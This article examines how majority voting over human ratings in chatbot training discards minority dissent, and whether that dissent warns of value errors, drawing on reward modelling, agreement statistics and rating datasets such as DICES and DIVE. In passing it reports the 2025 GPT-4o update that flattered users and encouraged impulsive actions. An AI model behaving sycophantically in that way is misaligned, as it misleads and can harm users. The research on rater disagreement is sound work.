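# Minority rater dissent as an early warning of value errors in AI models

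## How ratings become training labels and what majority voting removes

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge what their models write. Raters mark answers as safe or unsafe, score them for helpfulness, or pick the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train new models and to test finished ones. When raters disagree about an item, developers usually apply majority voting, which keeps the label that most raters chose and discards the other ratings. A dissent is a rating that differs from the one most raters gave the same item.

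Some researchers treat rater dissent mostly as noise, some as a legitimate perspective that a dataset should keep, and some as a possible warning that a model trained on the majority's labels will later behave in harmful or contentious ways. Weighing these views requires some knowledge of what happens to a rating after a rater submits it.

### From two answers to a reward

Many ratings are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a language model to answer questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the language model further.

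Majority voting removes individual judgments from the training labels. For example, MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, includes the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" Answer A lists some ways, while Answer B explains that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair as an example of raters disagreeing over safety. Four raters judged each pair in MultiPref, and each could also call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. If three chose A and one chose B, a majority vote would label A "chosen" and B "rejected", just as if all four had chosen A. Lambert notes that some projects collect finer judgments, on scales of up to eight points, and still reduce them to a binary signal before training.

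The reward model reads a prompt with one answer and puts out a single number, r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the dataset.

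For the pet item, the vote changes the training target. If the developer entered all four ratings as separate examples, the loss on the item would be lowest at a gap of about 1.1, where the formula gives A a 75% chance. With the majority label alone, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the item's own data set no limit. The gap is still limited because developers usually train for a single pass and the network shares its parameters across thousands of items. It takes experiments to find out how reward models actually score contested items, meaning items on which raters are substantially divided.

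OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, in the last step, the developer has the language model write new responses to a prompt, rates them with the reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. No rater sees these responses. Whatever the reward model learned from the pet item can now affect answers about other animals and other kinds of discipline.

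A single discarded rating will seldom change a model's behavior, however. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Many developers also buy fewer human ratings than they once did. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgment by an AI model costs under a cent. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so a majority vote taken beforehand affects it in the same way. Systematic dissent, which recurs among the same people or on the same kind of item, is more likely to affect the model.

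### Who the raters are, and why panels are small

Developers mostly buy ratings from vendors who hire and manage the raters. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches. Nvidia's open datasets show unusually clearly who the raters are. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters in the United States, engaged through the vendor Scale AI. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Workers who rate Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian that wages start at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", according to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned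 in It)* (2025).

Requirements like these select for competence but don't ensure that a panel includes members of the group an answer may demean or harm. The HelpSteer3 team also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before rating began, so raters never saw the items most likely to provoke a dispute about harm.

Each item is commonly rated by three to five people. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace this number to a 2008 paper on machine learning by Snow and colleagues, and object that researchers adopted it for testing models although nobody had justified it for that use. According to *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015), Snow and colleagues found that four non-experts together could match an expert at labeling emotion in text, and paid only two dollars for 7,000 such labels.

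There are reasonable arguments for a small panel. Two raters give no consensus signal, so *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three. Beyond that, extra raters bring diminishing returns, because the standard error of an average rating shrinks only with the square root of their number. *SHOE* (2026), a paper on evaluating systems that recognize what people do with objects, reports a standard error of 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with five raters; halving it would take twenty. Repeat ratings also use up budget that could go to new items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once ranked competing systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. Three ratings per item is still the default. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses that number across 20 datasets, though it notes that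 larger panels may matter where agreement is low.

These arguments all concern how well a panel estimates an average, a ranking or a consensus. The number of raters needed per item changes when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report from the *Forest vs Tree* simulations that adding items helps most when a developer wants to match the majority's answer, but that capturing the range of views requires more raters per item, often more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well between items and raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about twenty raters per item are enough to estimate how polarized raters are. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, in some cases, a fixed budget gives more reproducible comparisons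 of two models when it is spent on as many as 100 responses per item. These results concern reliable measurement, and none of the studies tests whether a larger panel catches harmful behavior.

### What agreement statistics measure

Dataset builders usually report agreement as one number for the whole collection. The percentage of matching labels is the simplest, and it flatters any dataset in which one label dominates. Take two raters who each mark 90% of answers safe and 10% harmful. If they handed out those labels at random they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains alongside its relatives, corrects for this:

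kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 90% of answers, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger panels, and weighted kappa counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is also about 0.44 in this example, but alpha also works with missing ratings and any number of raters.

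James points out that a low agreement score can mean vague instructions, poor training or a subjective question, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A high score can also hide a few raters who object to the same kind of answer every time, because thousands of easy items can outweigh their objections in the average.

The HelpSteer2 project began with three raters per item and added two when the first three were far apart. It then kept the three ratings closest to each other, removed raters who were "untrusted" or consistently disagreed with others, and dropped the items on which large differences remained, about 10% of the total. This filtering removed roughly half of all ratings. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Clearer instructions account for part of the rise, so some of the early disagreement was probably confusion. But Wang and colleagues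 acknowledge that raters can also differ because of subjectivity or individual preference, and removing raters who consistently disagree removes systematic dissent along with carelessness. HelpSteer3-Preference followed much the same procedure and reports a kappa of 0.890 for the ratings that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref on unfiltered preferences.

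### What a panel of five can detect

Suppose that 10% of people would find a certain output harmful, and that a developer draws five raters at random. The chance that none of the five objects is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so at least one objects 41% of the time. For a majority to object, three or more of the five must come from the 10%, and that happens only 0.9% of the time. In the great majority of cases where someone on the panel saw the harm, the vote erases it. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives:

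| Raters per item | At least one objects | More than half object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 88% | under 0.001% |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone who raises the objection, but its majority label is also more likely to omit it. Hiring more raters therefore helps only a developer who looks at the individual ratings. It is also optimistic to assume that raters are drawn at random. If a vendor's pool contains nobody from the 10%, a panel of any size will miss the objection.

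A lone objection is weak evidence of a real problem until it recurs, because raters also object to harmless outputs by mistake. Suppose each rater does so 5% of the time. Then 23% of harmless outputs will draw at least one objection from a panel of five. If one output in twenty is of the kind that 10% of people find harmful, only about 9% of the outputs that draw an objection will be of that kind. That 9% is the signal's precision. Its sensitivity, the share of real problems that draw at least one objection, is the 41% from the table. Both figures follow from invented rates.

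### Value errors, and three claims about dissent

A value error is model behavior that conflicts with values that its developer states or that the people affected can reasonably demand. Developers state such values in a model specification, a written account of how the model should behave. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a value error by OpenAI's own standard, because its specification explicitly discourages sycophancy. What affected people can reasonably demand is harder to determine, and one person's dislike of an answer is not enough to determine it. A preference for shorter replies, for instance, does not involve values in this sense.

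Dissenting raters can be wrong, and so can majorities, for the same reasons. Raters misread instructions and get tired, and they may reward a confident answer that is false, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. They may also understand the item and still demand something that others have no duty to accept.

Arguments for keeping dissent often run together three claims, which need different evidence. The sections that follow test each of them.

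1. Dissent shows that a label is wrong or contested.
2. Dissent shows where a model misbehaves.
3. Dissent appears early enough to prevent harm.

A larger panel or a careful expert can examine an item to check whether its label is wrong or contested. This doesn't require training a model.

Raters have often never seen output from the model whose misbehavior is in question. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 different models, so a disagreement over one of those answers does not directly show how a chatbot later trained on the data behaves. To support the claim that dissent warns of misbehavior, researchers would have to measure the trained model's faults and find them concentrated where raters had disagreed.

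Preventing harm is the most demanding use of dissent, because the dissent has to come before the harm, someone has to notice it among many false alarms, and it has to be specific enough to act on. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, the other tests looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

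## The view that most dissent is error, taste or ambiguity

The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off turned out to be right, but a developer has to decide how to handle an objection before anyone knows whether it is correct. If one rater objects to an answer and four others see nothing wrong with it, the simplest explanation is that the one rater made a mistake. The five may also want different things from a chatbot, or may have read an unclear question differently. None of these explanations suggests harm, and each gives the developer a reason to combine the ratings without investigating the objection.

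### Why majorities are usually right

The mathematical argument for majority voting goes back to a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem's modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right makes another no more or less likely to be right. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches 100%.

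If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (20.5%), exactly four (41.0%) and all five (32.8%).

On the same numbers, dissent seems common and mostly mistaken. All five raters agree on only a third of items, so two-thirds of items have at least one dissenter, even though every item has a clear right answer. When the panel splits four to one, the majority is right 64 times as often as the lone dissenter, so a developer who sided with lone dissenters would be wrong more than 98% of the time. When the panel splits three to two, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single rater.

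### Weighing raters by their record

Majority voting counts careful and careless raters equally. A developer would like to give the careful ones more weight but usually has no correct labels to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method estimates the raters' error rates and the true labels together:

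1. The algorithm gives each item a provisional label, usually its majority vote.
2. It treats the provisional labels as true and counts each rater's errors. This produces a table for every rater, called a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater answers "harmful" or "safe" when the truth is "harmful", and how often when the truth is "safe". The algorithm also counts how common each label is.
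3. It returns to each item and uses the tables to calculate how probable each label is.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to its probabilities, until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the algorithm multiplies how common a label is by the chance that each rater would have answered as they did if that label were true. Suppose that 20% of answers are harmful. Rater A flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of safe ones, while raters B and C each flag 40% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones. A flags an answer, and B and C pass it:

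Harmful: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065

Safe: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.014

The answer has an 82% probability of being harmful, although the majority voted the other way. If A flagged 30% of all answers regardless of their content, the probability would be only 9%, the same as with B's and C's votes alone. The method can therefore give a dissenter's vote more weight than the majority's when the dissenter has a good record.

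*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes this as one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing, and researchers now also apply it to AI raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two language models and set the starting estimates with 400 human-labeled examples.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of error tables to score AI systems without choosing a single label for each item. On a right-or-wrong scale, an answer that is 82% likely to be correct scores 0.82 points. They tested the method on MT-Bench, in which 65 raters judged answers from six language models, and measured how much the models' ranking shifted when they left out some raters at random. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 with majority voting, 0.22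 with Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 with STABLEVAL.

The practical gain was small, since all three methods ranked the six models in the same order when they used every rater. The methods differed more in simulations where Bonagiri and colleagues knew the true scores. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, majority voting produced more than twice the error of Dawid and Skene's method. But with only three ratings per item, the usual number, majority voting came closer to the true scores than STABLEVAL did, and Dawid and Skene's method came closest.

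### Removing avoidable disagreement

A developer can also prevent mistakes before they enter the data. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short tasks, and a pilot study in which researchers examine each disagreement to see whether a clearer task would have prevented it. Disagreement about how many times a name occurs in a document means someone has miscounted, but Kraus and Kroll want to keep disagreement about whether a remark is sexist, because raters draw on their own experience and beliefs to judge it.

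Fewer mistakes would also make dissent more useful as a warning. In the earlier example with invented rates, cutting the rate at which each rater mistakenly objects to harmless outputs from 5% to 1% would raise precision from about 9% to 31%.

That holds only if the training doesn't also teach raters to stop raising valid objections. Kraus and Kroll describe UCLA researchers who focused on getting their raters to agree about violence on television. The raters did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

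Raters can disagree widely even after good preparation, as Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows. They had two filters meant to keep inappropriate questions from reaching a company chatbot, and picked 50 questions on which the filters disagreed. They then asked 80 people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Participants first saw an example and did a practice question, and Kraus and Kroll excluded six others who failed an attention check. Agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Kraus and Kroll averaged the ratings, found that participants leaned towards "yes", and chose the stricter filter. They had to choose one, and the average was a reasonable basis for the choice.

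In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much disagreement a task makes unavoidable. They give a small sample to two new raters with relevant expertise, the same instructions and no time limit. Fatigue and haste should explain little of the disagreement under these conditions, so they attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to ambiguity in the task.

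A developer who already knows how the model should behave can settle the answer in the guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, and differences between them are treated as data. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues consider neither superior, but they object to datasets that mix the two, because the labels then neither record the range of opinion nor reflect one rule consistently.

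Their example of a prescriptive user is a social media company that trains a moderation model to apply its content policy. A chatbot developer with a model specification is in much the same position. If the specification requires the model to refuse a request, a rater who would have liked an answer is giving an opinion about the policy, which the developer can't use as a label for what the policy requires. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which belief the developer chose and argue against it.

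Röttger and colleagues tested how much difference guidelines make. They took 200 Twitter posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one over whether the post was hateful, and gave them to three new groups of 20 raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
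| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even though every post had drawn disagreement before. A short definition didn't reduce it. The number of dissents in a dataset therefore depends heavily on what the developer asked, so comparing dissent across datasets is risky. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether the guidelines led to better answers than the raters' own judgment.

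Dissent is useful even in prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues describe it as "a call to action", because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. A developer has to look at the item to find out which.

### What raters of chatbot answers disagree about

Rater error is only part of the case against treating dissent as a warning. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which the original releases had combined, to study why raters disagreed. MultiPref labels preferences as slight or significant, so they converted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores to match, counting a one-point difference as slight and a difference of two or more as significant.

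They called a pair of answers diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs on which the raters expressed only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

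| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

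These figures are approximate. Three of the researchers applied the categories to 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individual raters like, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. Even dissent in the "errors" row isn't necessarily careless, because the row covers pairs in which an answer contained a mistake that some raters missed or took less seriously than others did. The dissenter may be the only rater who noticed the mistake.

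Most of the disagreement between raters isn't about harm. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and raters disagreed about which answer they preferred. A developer who investigated every diverging pair as a possible value error would spend most of their time on disagreements like this. In HelpSteer2, only the 4% of diverging pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer look likely to involve harm. In MultiPref, the three categories most closely related to harm (safety concerns, comply or refuse, and two kinds of refusal) cover at most 41% of diverging pairs, since the categories may overlap. Many of those disagreements are about how to phrase a refusal, which need not involve a value error.

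The gap between the datasets probably comes partly from their prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic assembled to train models to be harmless, which provoke more disputes about safety. The raw amount of dissent is a poor warning of value errors because it mostly reflects taste and unclear requests. A developer can improve the odds of finding value errors by sorting disputes by cause before investigating them.

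### When raters share a blind spot

Condorcet's theorem assumes that raters are independent. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which presents a faster version of the Dawid-Skene algorithm, justifies this assumption by saying that crowd workers generally don't know each other and so don't influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of influence. People who never meet can still make the same errors if they rely on the same evidence or have learned to look at things in the same way. Raters who work for one vendor read the same instructions, and those who worked on HelpSteer2 all lived in the United States.

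A small change to the earlier example shows how this affects a vote. Suppose 90% of answers are ordinary, and each rater judges them correctly 87% of the time. The other 10% demean a group that few raters know much about, in a way most raters miss, so each rater judges them correctly only 20% of the time. Averaged over all answers, each rater is still right about 80% of the time.

A majority of five is now right on 98% of the ordinary answers but only 6% of the demeaning ones. On the demeaning answers, a single rater would do better and a panel of 21 would do worse, at about 0.1%. The majority is still right on 89% of all answers, so a routine accuracy check would hardly reveal the problem. Larger panels can't raise that figure much, because in the encyclopedia's more realistic version of the theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which circumstances don't mislead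 the voters, which is 90% here.

The blind spot also makes a lone dissent more likely to be right. With fully independent raters, a lone dissenter on a panel of five was right 1.5% of the time. Here the figure is 11%, and almost all of the correct dissents concern the demeaning answers. Someone who read the dissents one by one would still find about nine in ten mistaken, and would have to group them by subject to see that lone dissents about the demeaning answers were right 98% of the time. Averages that make dissent look like noise can thus hide a kind of item on which it is nearly always correct. These rates are invented, and it would take data from real panels to learn how often such blind spots occur.

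Dietrich (2008) argues that the theorem's two assumptions are never justified together. Raters' errors look independent only when we hold fixed the circumstances the raters share, such as their instructions and background. But some of those circumstances are misleading, and under those the typical rater is wrong more often than right.

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve this problem, because it also assumes that raters err independently given the true label. For example, five raters might judge 1,000 answers, of which 50 are openly harmful and 100 are harmful in a way that only one of the five recognizes. All five flag the first 50, and that one rater also flags the other 100. The algorithm takes its initial labels from the majority vote, so it starts with those 100 answers labeled safe. It then estimates that the dissenter raises a false alarm on 11% of safe answers and that the other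 four make no errors, and these estimates confirm the initial labels. The method can uphold a lone objection from a rater whose other objections the panel shares, but it counts one person's systematic dissent as unreliability.

Bonagiri and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the eight raters in ConvAbuse, a real dataset of conversations rated for abuse, at between 0.52 and 0.80. But according to Röttger and colleagues, the dataset's creators wanted the views of expert raters and gave them guidelines that left considerable room for personal judgment. The rater with the lowest score may have been careless or may have held a different view of what counts as abuse, and the estimate can't show which. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that models that estimate rater accuracy can obscure genuine minority perspectives, and that shared biases among raters violate the models' independence assumption.

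### When no answer is correct

The jury theorem also applies only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may have no correct answer, and that philosophers dispute whether moral judgments have one. Without a correct answer, voting only shows which opinion is more common. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a panel of five will vote for the short one 68% of the time, and a panel of thousands will almost always do so. The larger panel identifies the majority's taste more reliably, but the other 40% aren't mistaken.

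Following the majority of raters on answer length does little harm, since a user can ask for a longer answer. The same reasoning applies less well to hate speech or safety. Raters of the hate-speech dataset HateXplain sometimes marked the same words in a post but chose different labels, which inattention is unlikely to explain. Ratings of toxic or unsafe text also differ between social groups, which is consistent with people applying different standards.

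Some disputes have an answer once the question is clear. The encyclopedia gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters may be choosing the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. "Which response is better?" can be just as ambiguous, and better instructions would help. A developer can also write a standard, such as a model specification. The theorem doesn't depend on objective moral truths, so a standard that people have constructed will do if it exists before the vote. This is the best argument for combining the ratings of people who are applying a written policy.

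A correct label then means only that the raters applied the policy correctly. If the policy overlooks a harm, well-trained raters will approve the harmful answer without dissent. Prescriptive ratings can detect departures from the developer's stated values, but they are much less suited to detecting the other kind of value error, in which the model follows the policy yet fails people who could reasonably have demanded something else.

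## The view that dissent is a legitimate perspective

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep differing labels on subjective tasks because several can be valid. Perspectivists are mainly concerned with the people whom a developer's policy overlooks. They accept that raters make mistakes, but they reject the assumption that whenever two people disagree about whether an answer is unsafe or offensive, at least one must be mistaken.

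### Where the view comes from

In "Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty count among the myths the beliefs that every item has one true label and that disagreement is bad. In their account, CrowdTruth, a rating depends on the rater, the content and the question, and these three affect one another. Disagreement can therefore come from the content or the question as well as from the rater.

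Later writers focused more on whose views a dataset contains. In 2021, Valerio Basile and colleagues called for a "perspectivist turn" in how researchers produce ground truth, the labels they treat as correct. Barbara Plank's 2022 paper used the term "human label variation", which is more neutral than "disagreement", and put the word "problem" in quotation marks in its title.

The view also draws on Donna Haraway's philosophical argument that all knowledge is situated in people's experience, so no single perspective is complete. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) start from this argument in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*. They cite a study in which members of a community recognized gang-related items in Twitter images that trained social work students had missed. On this account, a rater who objects alone may know something that the other raters don't.

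### What dissenters are owed

Perspectivism also makes a moral case for keeping dissent, apart from the useful knowledge it provides. A chatbot applies much the same standard of harm to all its users, and a developer who sets that standard by majority vote has chosen whose judgment to follow. People who would have set it differently have a claim to representation, much as citizens have a right to vote whether or not their votes predict the winner.

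Perspectivists describe their data in terms that reflect this view. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, write of rater "diversity" instead of bias to avoid assuming that differences between raters should be removed. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, call disagreement on borderline cases a signal of "diverse, legitimate viewpoints".

The moral claim that dissent is a legitimate perspective does not depend on whether dissent predicts a model's faults, and accepting the claim gives no reason to expect that it will.

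The claim doesn't specify what representation requires. A model has to give some answer, but raters' demands conflict. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that safety ratings contradict one another and that existing ways of combining them don't remove the contradiction. The claim also needs a limit, since a rater who finds a slur harmless also has a perspective. Perspectivism is a reason to record that rating, but a developer needs a further standard, such as what affected people can reasonably demand, to decide whether to act on it.

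Random rating errors don't express a view, so they don't deserve representation. Perspectivists have therefore looked for patterns in dissent. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) argue that majority voting hides disagreements about safety that correlate with raters' social identities, and researchers can now check this claim against several datasets.

### Ratings of chatbot conversations

DICES was the first large test of this idea on chatbot safety. The main part of the dataset contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A group of 123 raters in the United States, spread across age groups and ethnicities, each judged the chatbot's last response in every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. Removing 19 raters for low-quality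 work left 104 ratings per conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters marked this response unsafe. (*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* gives 71% and 44%.) Most of the 104 raters marked it unsafe, so a vote of the whole pool would have caught the problem, but a panel of five might miss it, depending on whom the vendor hired. A majority of the panel would object 84% of the time if each member had a 70% chance of objecting, but only 25% of the time if each had a 36% chance.

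To look for a general pattern beyond single examples, Homan and colleagues analyzed the ratings of 252 people on 1,340 conversations, including a second set that raters in India and the United States had judged. Their Bayesian multilevel model gives each rater and each conversation a baseline, because some people flag more than others and some conversations are worse than others. It then estimates how much belonging to a group, or to a combination of groups, shifts a rating beyond those baselines.

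Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. In the model's estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were much less likely than White raters of either gender to rate one as safe. Age also seemed to matter, though the paper describes the direction of the effect inconsistently. Some groups were very small (only ten raters identified as Indigenous), so estimates for particular combinations need replication.

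Homan and colleagues also had to separate dissent from carelessness. They treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability, much as in the filtering of HelpSteer2. But they checked each suspected rater's responses by hand before removing anyone, which made them less likely to exclude someone just for holding a minority view.

### When the experts side with the minority

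Google's trust-and-safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee evaluations, also labeled the 350 conversations. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang and colleagues compared their labels with the majority vote of the 104 raters:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Most raters: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the raters' majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. The majority rated as unsafe only 40% of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe. In one of these, the user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and wondered why the user wanted to know. The experts labeled this unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. The other 34 objected or were unsure. Many of them may have agreed with the experts, but a majority vote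 would have discarded their ratings.

Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in expertise. Experts know the company's policies, while ordinary raters know from their own lives which harms people experience. Some of the data fit this account. When experts and raters gave reasons for calling a response unsafe, they agreed least about which responses broke company-specific guidelines. In one conversation, a user talked happily about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the experts marked the chatbot's friendly reply unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, an objection few people would know to make from experience.

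The account fits bias less well. Experts cited bias over inherited traits such as race about twice as often as raters did (24.6% against 11.6%) and bias over gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%), even though lived experience should help raters most in recognizing bias. This is probably because even a diverse pool contains many people who aren't the target of a given remark, and they can outvote those who are.

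The comparison is strong evidence that many majority labels are contested, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. The dataset includes no information about the experts' backgrounds, and one person proposed each expert label before five others verified it.

### Ratings of images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with AI-generated images and a more carefully balanced pool of raters to create the DIVE dataset. They divided 637 raters into 30 groups of similar size by combining two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs from a public challenge whose participants submitted pairs they considered unsafe. Each rater scored about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

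Rastogi and colleagues measured group differences as the chance that a member of one group gives a higher score than a member of another, so 50% means no difference. When rating harm to themselves, Black raters scored higher than White raters 57% of the time, and women scored higher than men 55% of the time. The youngest raters scored higher than the oldest 50.3% of the time, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter.

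Narrower groups were sometimes more united. The team divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest generation and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for young Black raters. Averages for broad groups can therefore hide a smaller group whose members tend to agree with each other.

To find out whether these differences would change a label, Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary panels. For each pair, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then picked out the pairs that the group's panel usually called unsafe and the other panel usually called safe. The South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 pairs in the bias category that the other panels passed, or about 6% of the category's 450 pairs. In each of the three categories (bias, violence and explicit content), women's panels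 flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men's panels passed.

These are small shares of a set chosen to provoke disagreement. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged every pair, and the team preferred pairs on which they and the original submitter were split. This selection also complicates the team's finding that policy raters missed many bias cases that the diverse raters considered harmful. It favored pairs that a minority of policy raters had flagged, so the policy majority was bound to look lenient. Two automated safety classifiers also missed many of the bias cases, which is better evidence of a blind spot because they played no part in the selection.

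In the DIVE ratings, the differences between groups of raters aren't limited to images that depict the rater's own group. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *"Just a strange pic"*, tested whether people were simply reacting more strongly to such images. When they removed the 350 sexual or gender-related pairs, the difference between men and women hardly changed. Removing images about race and nationality likewise left the difference between White and non-White raters almost as it was.

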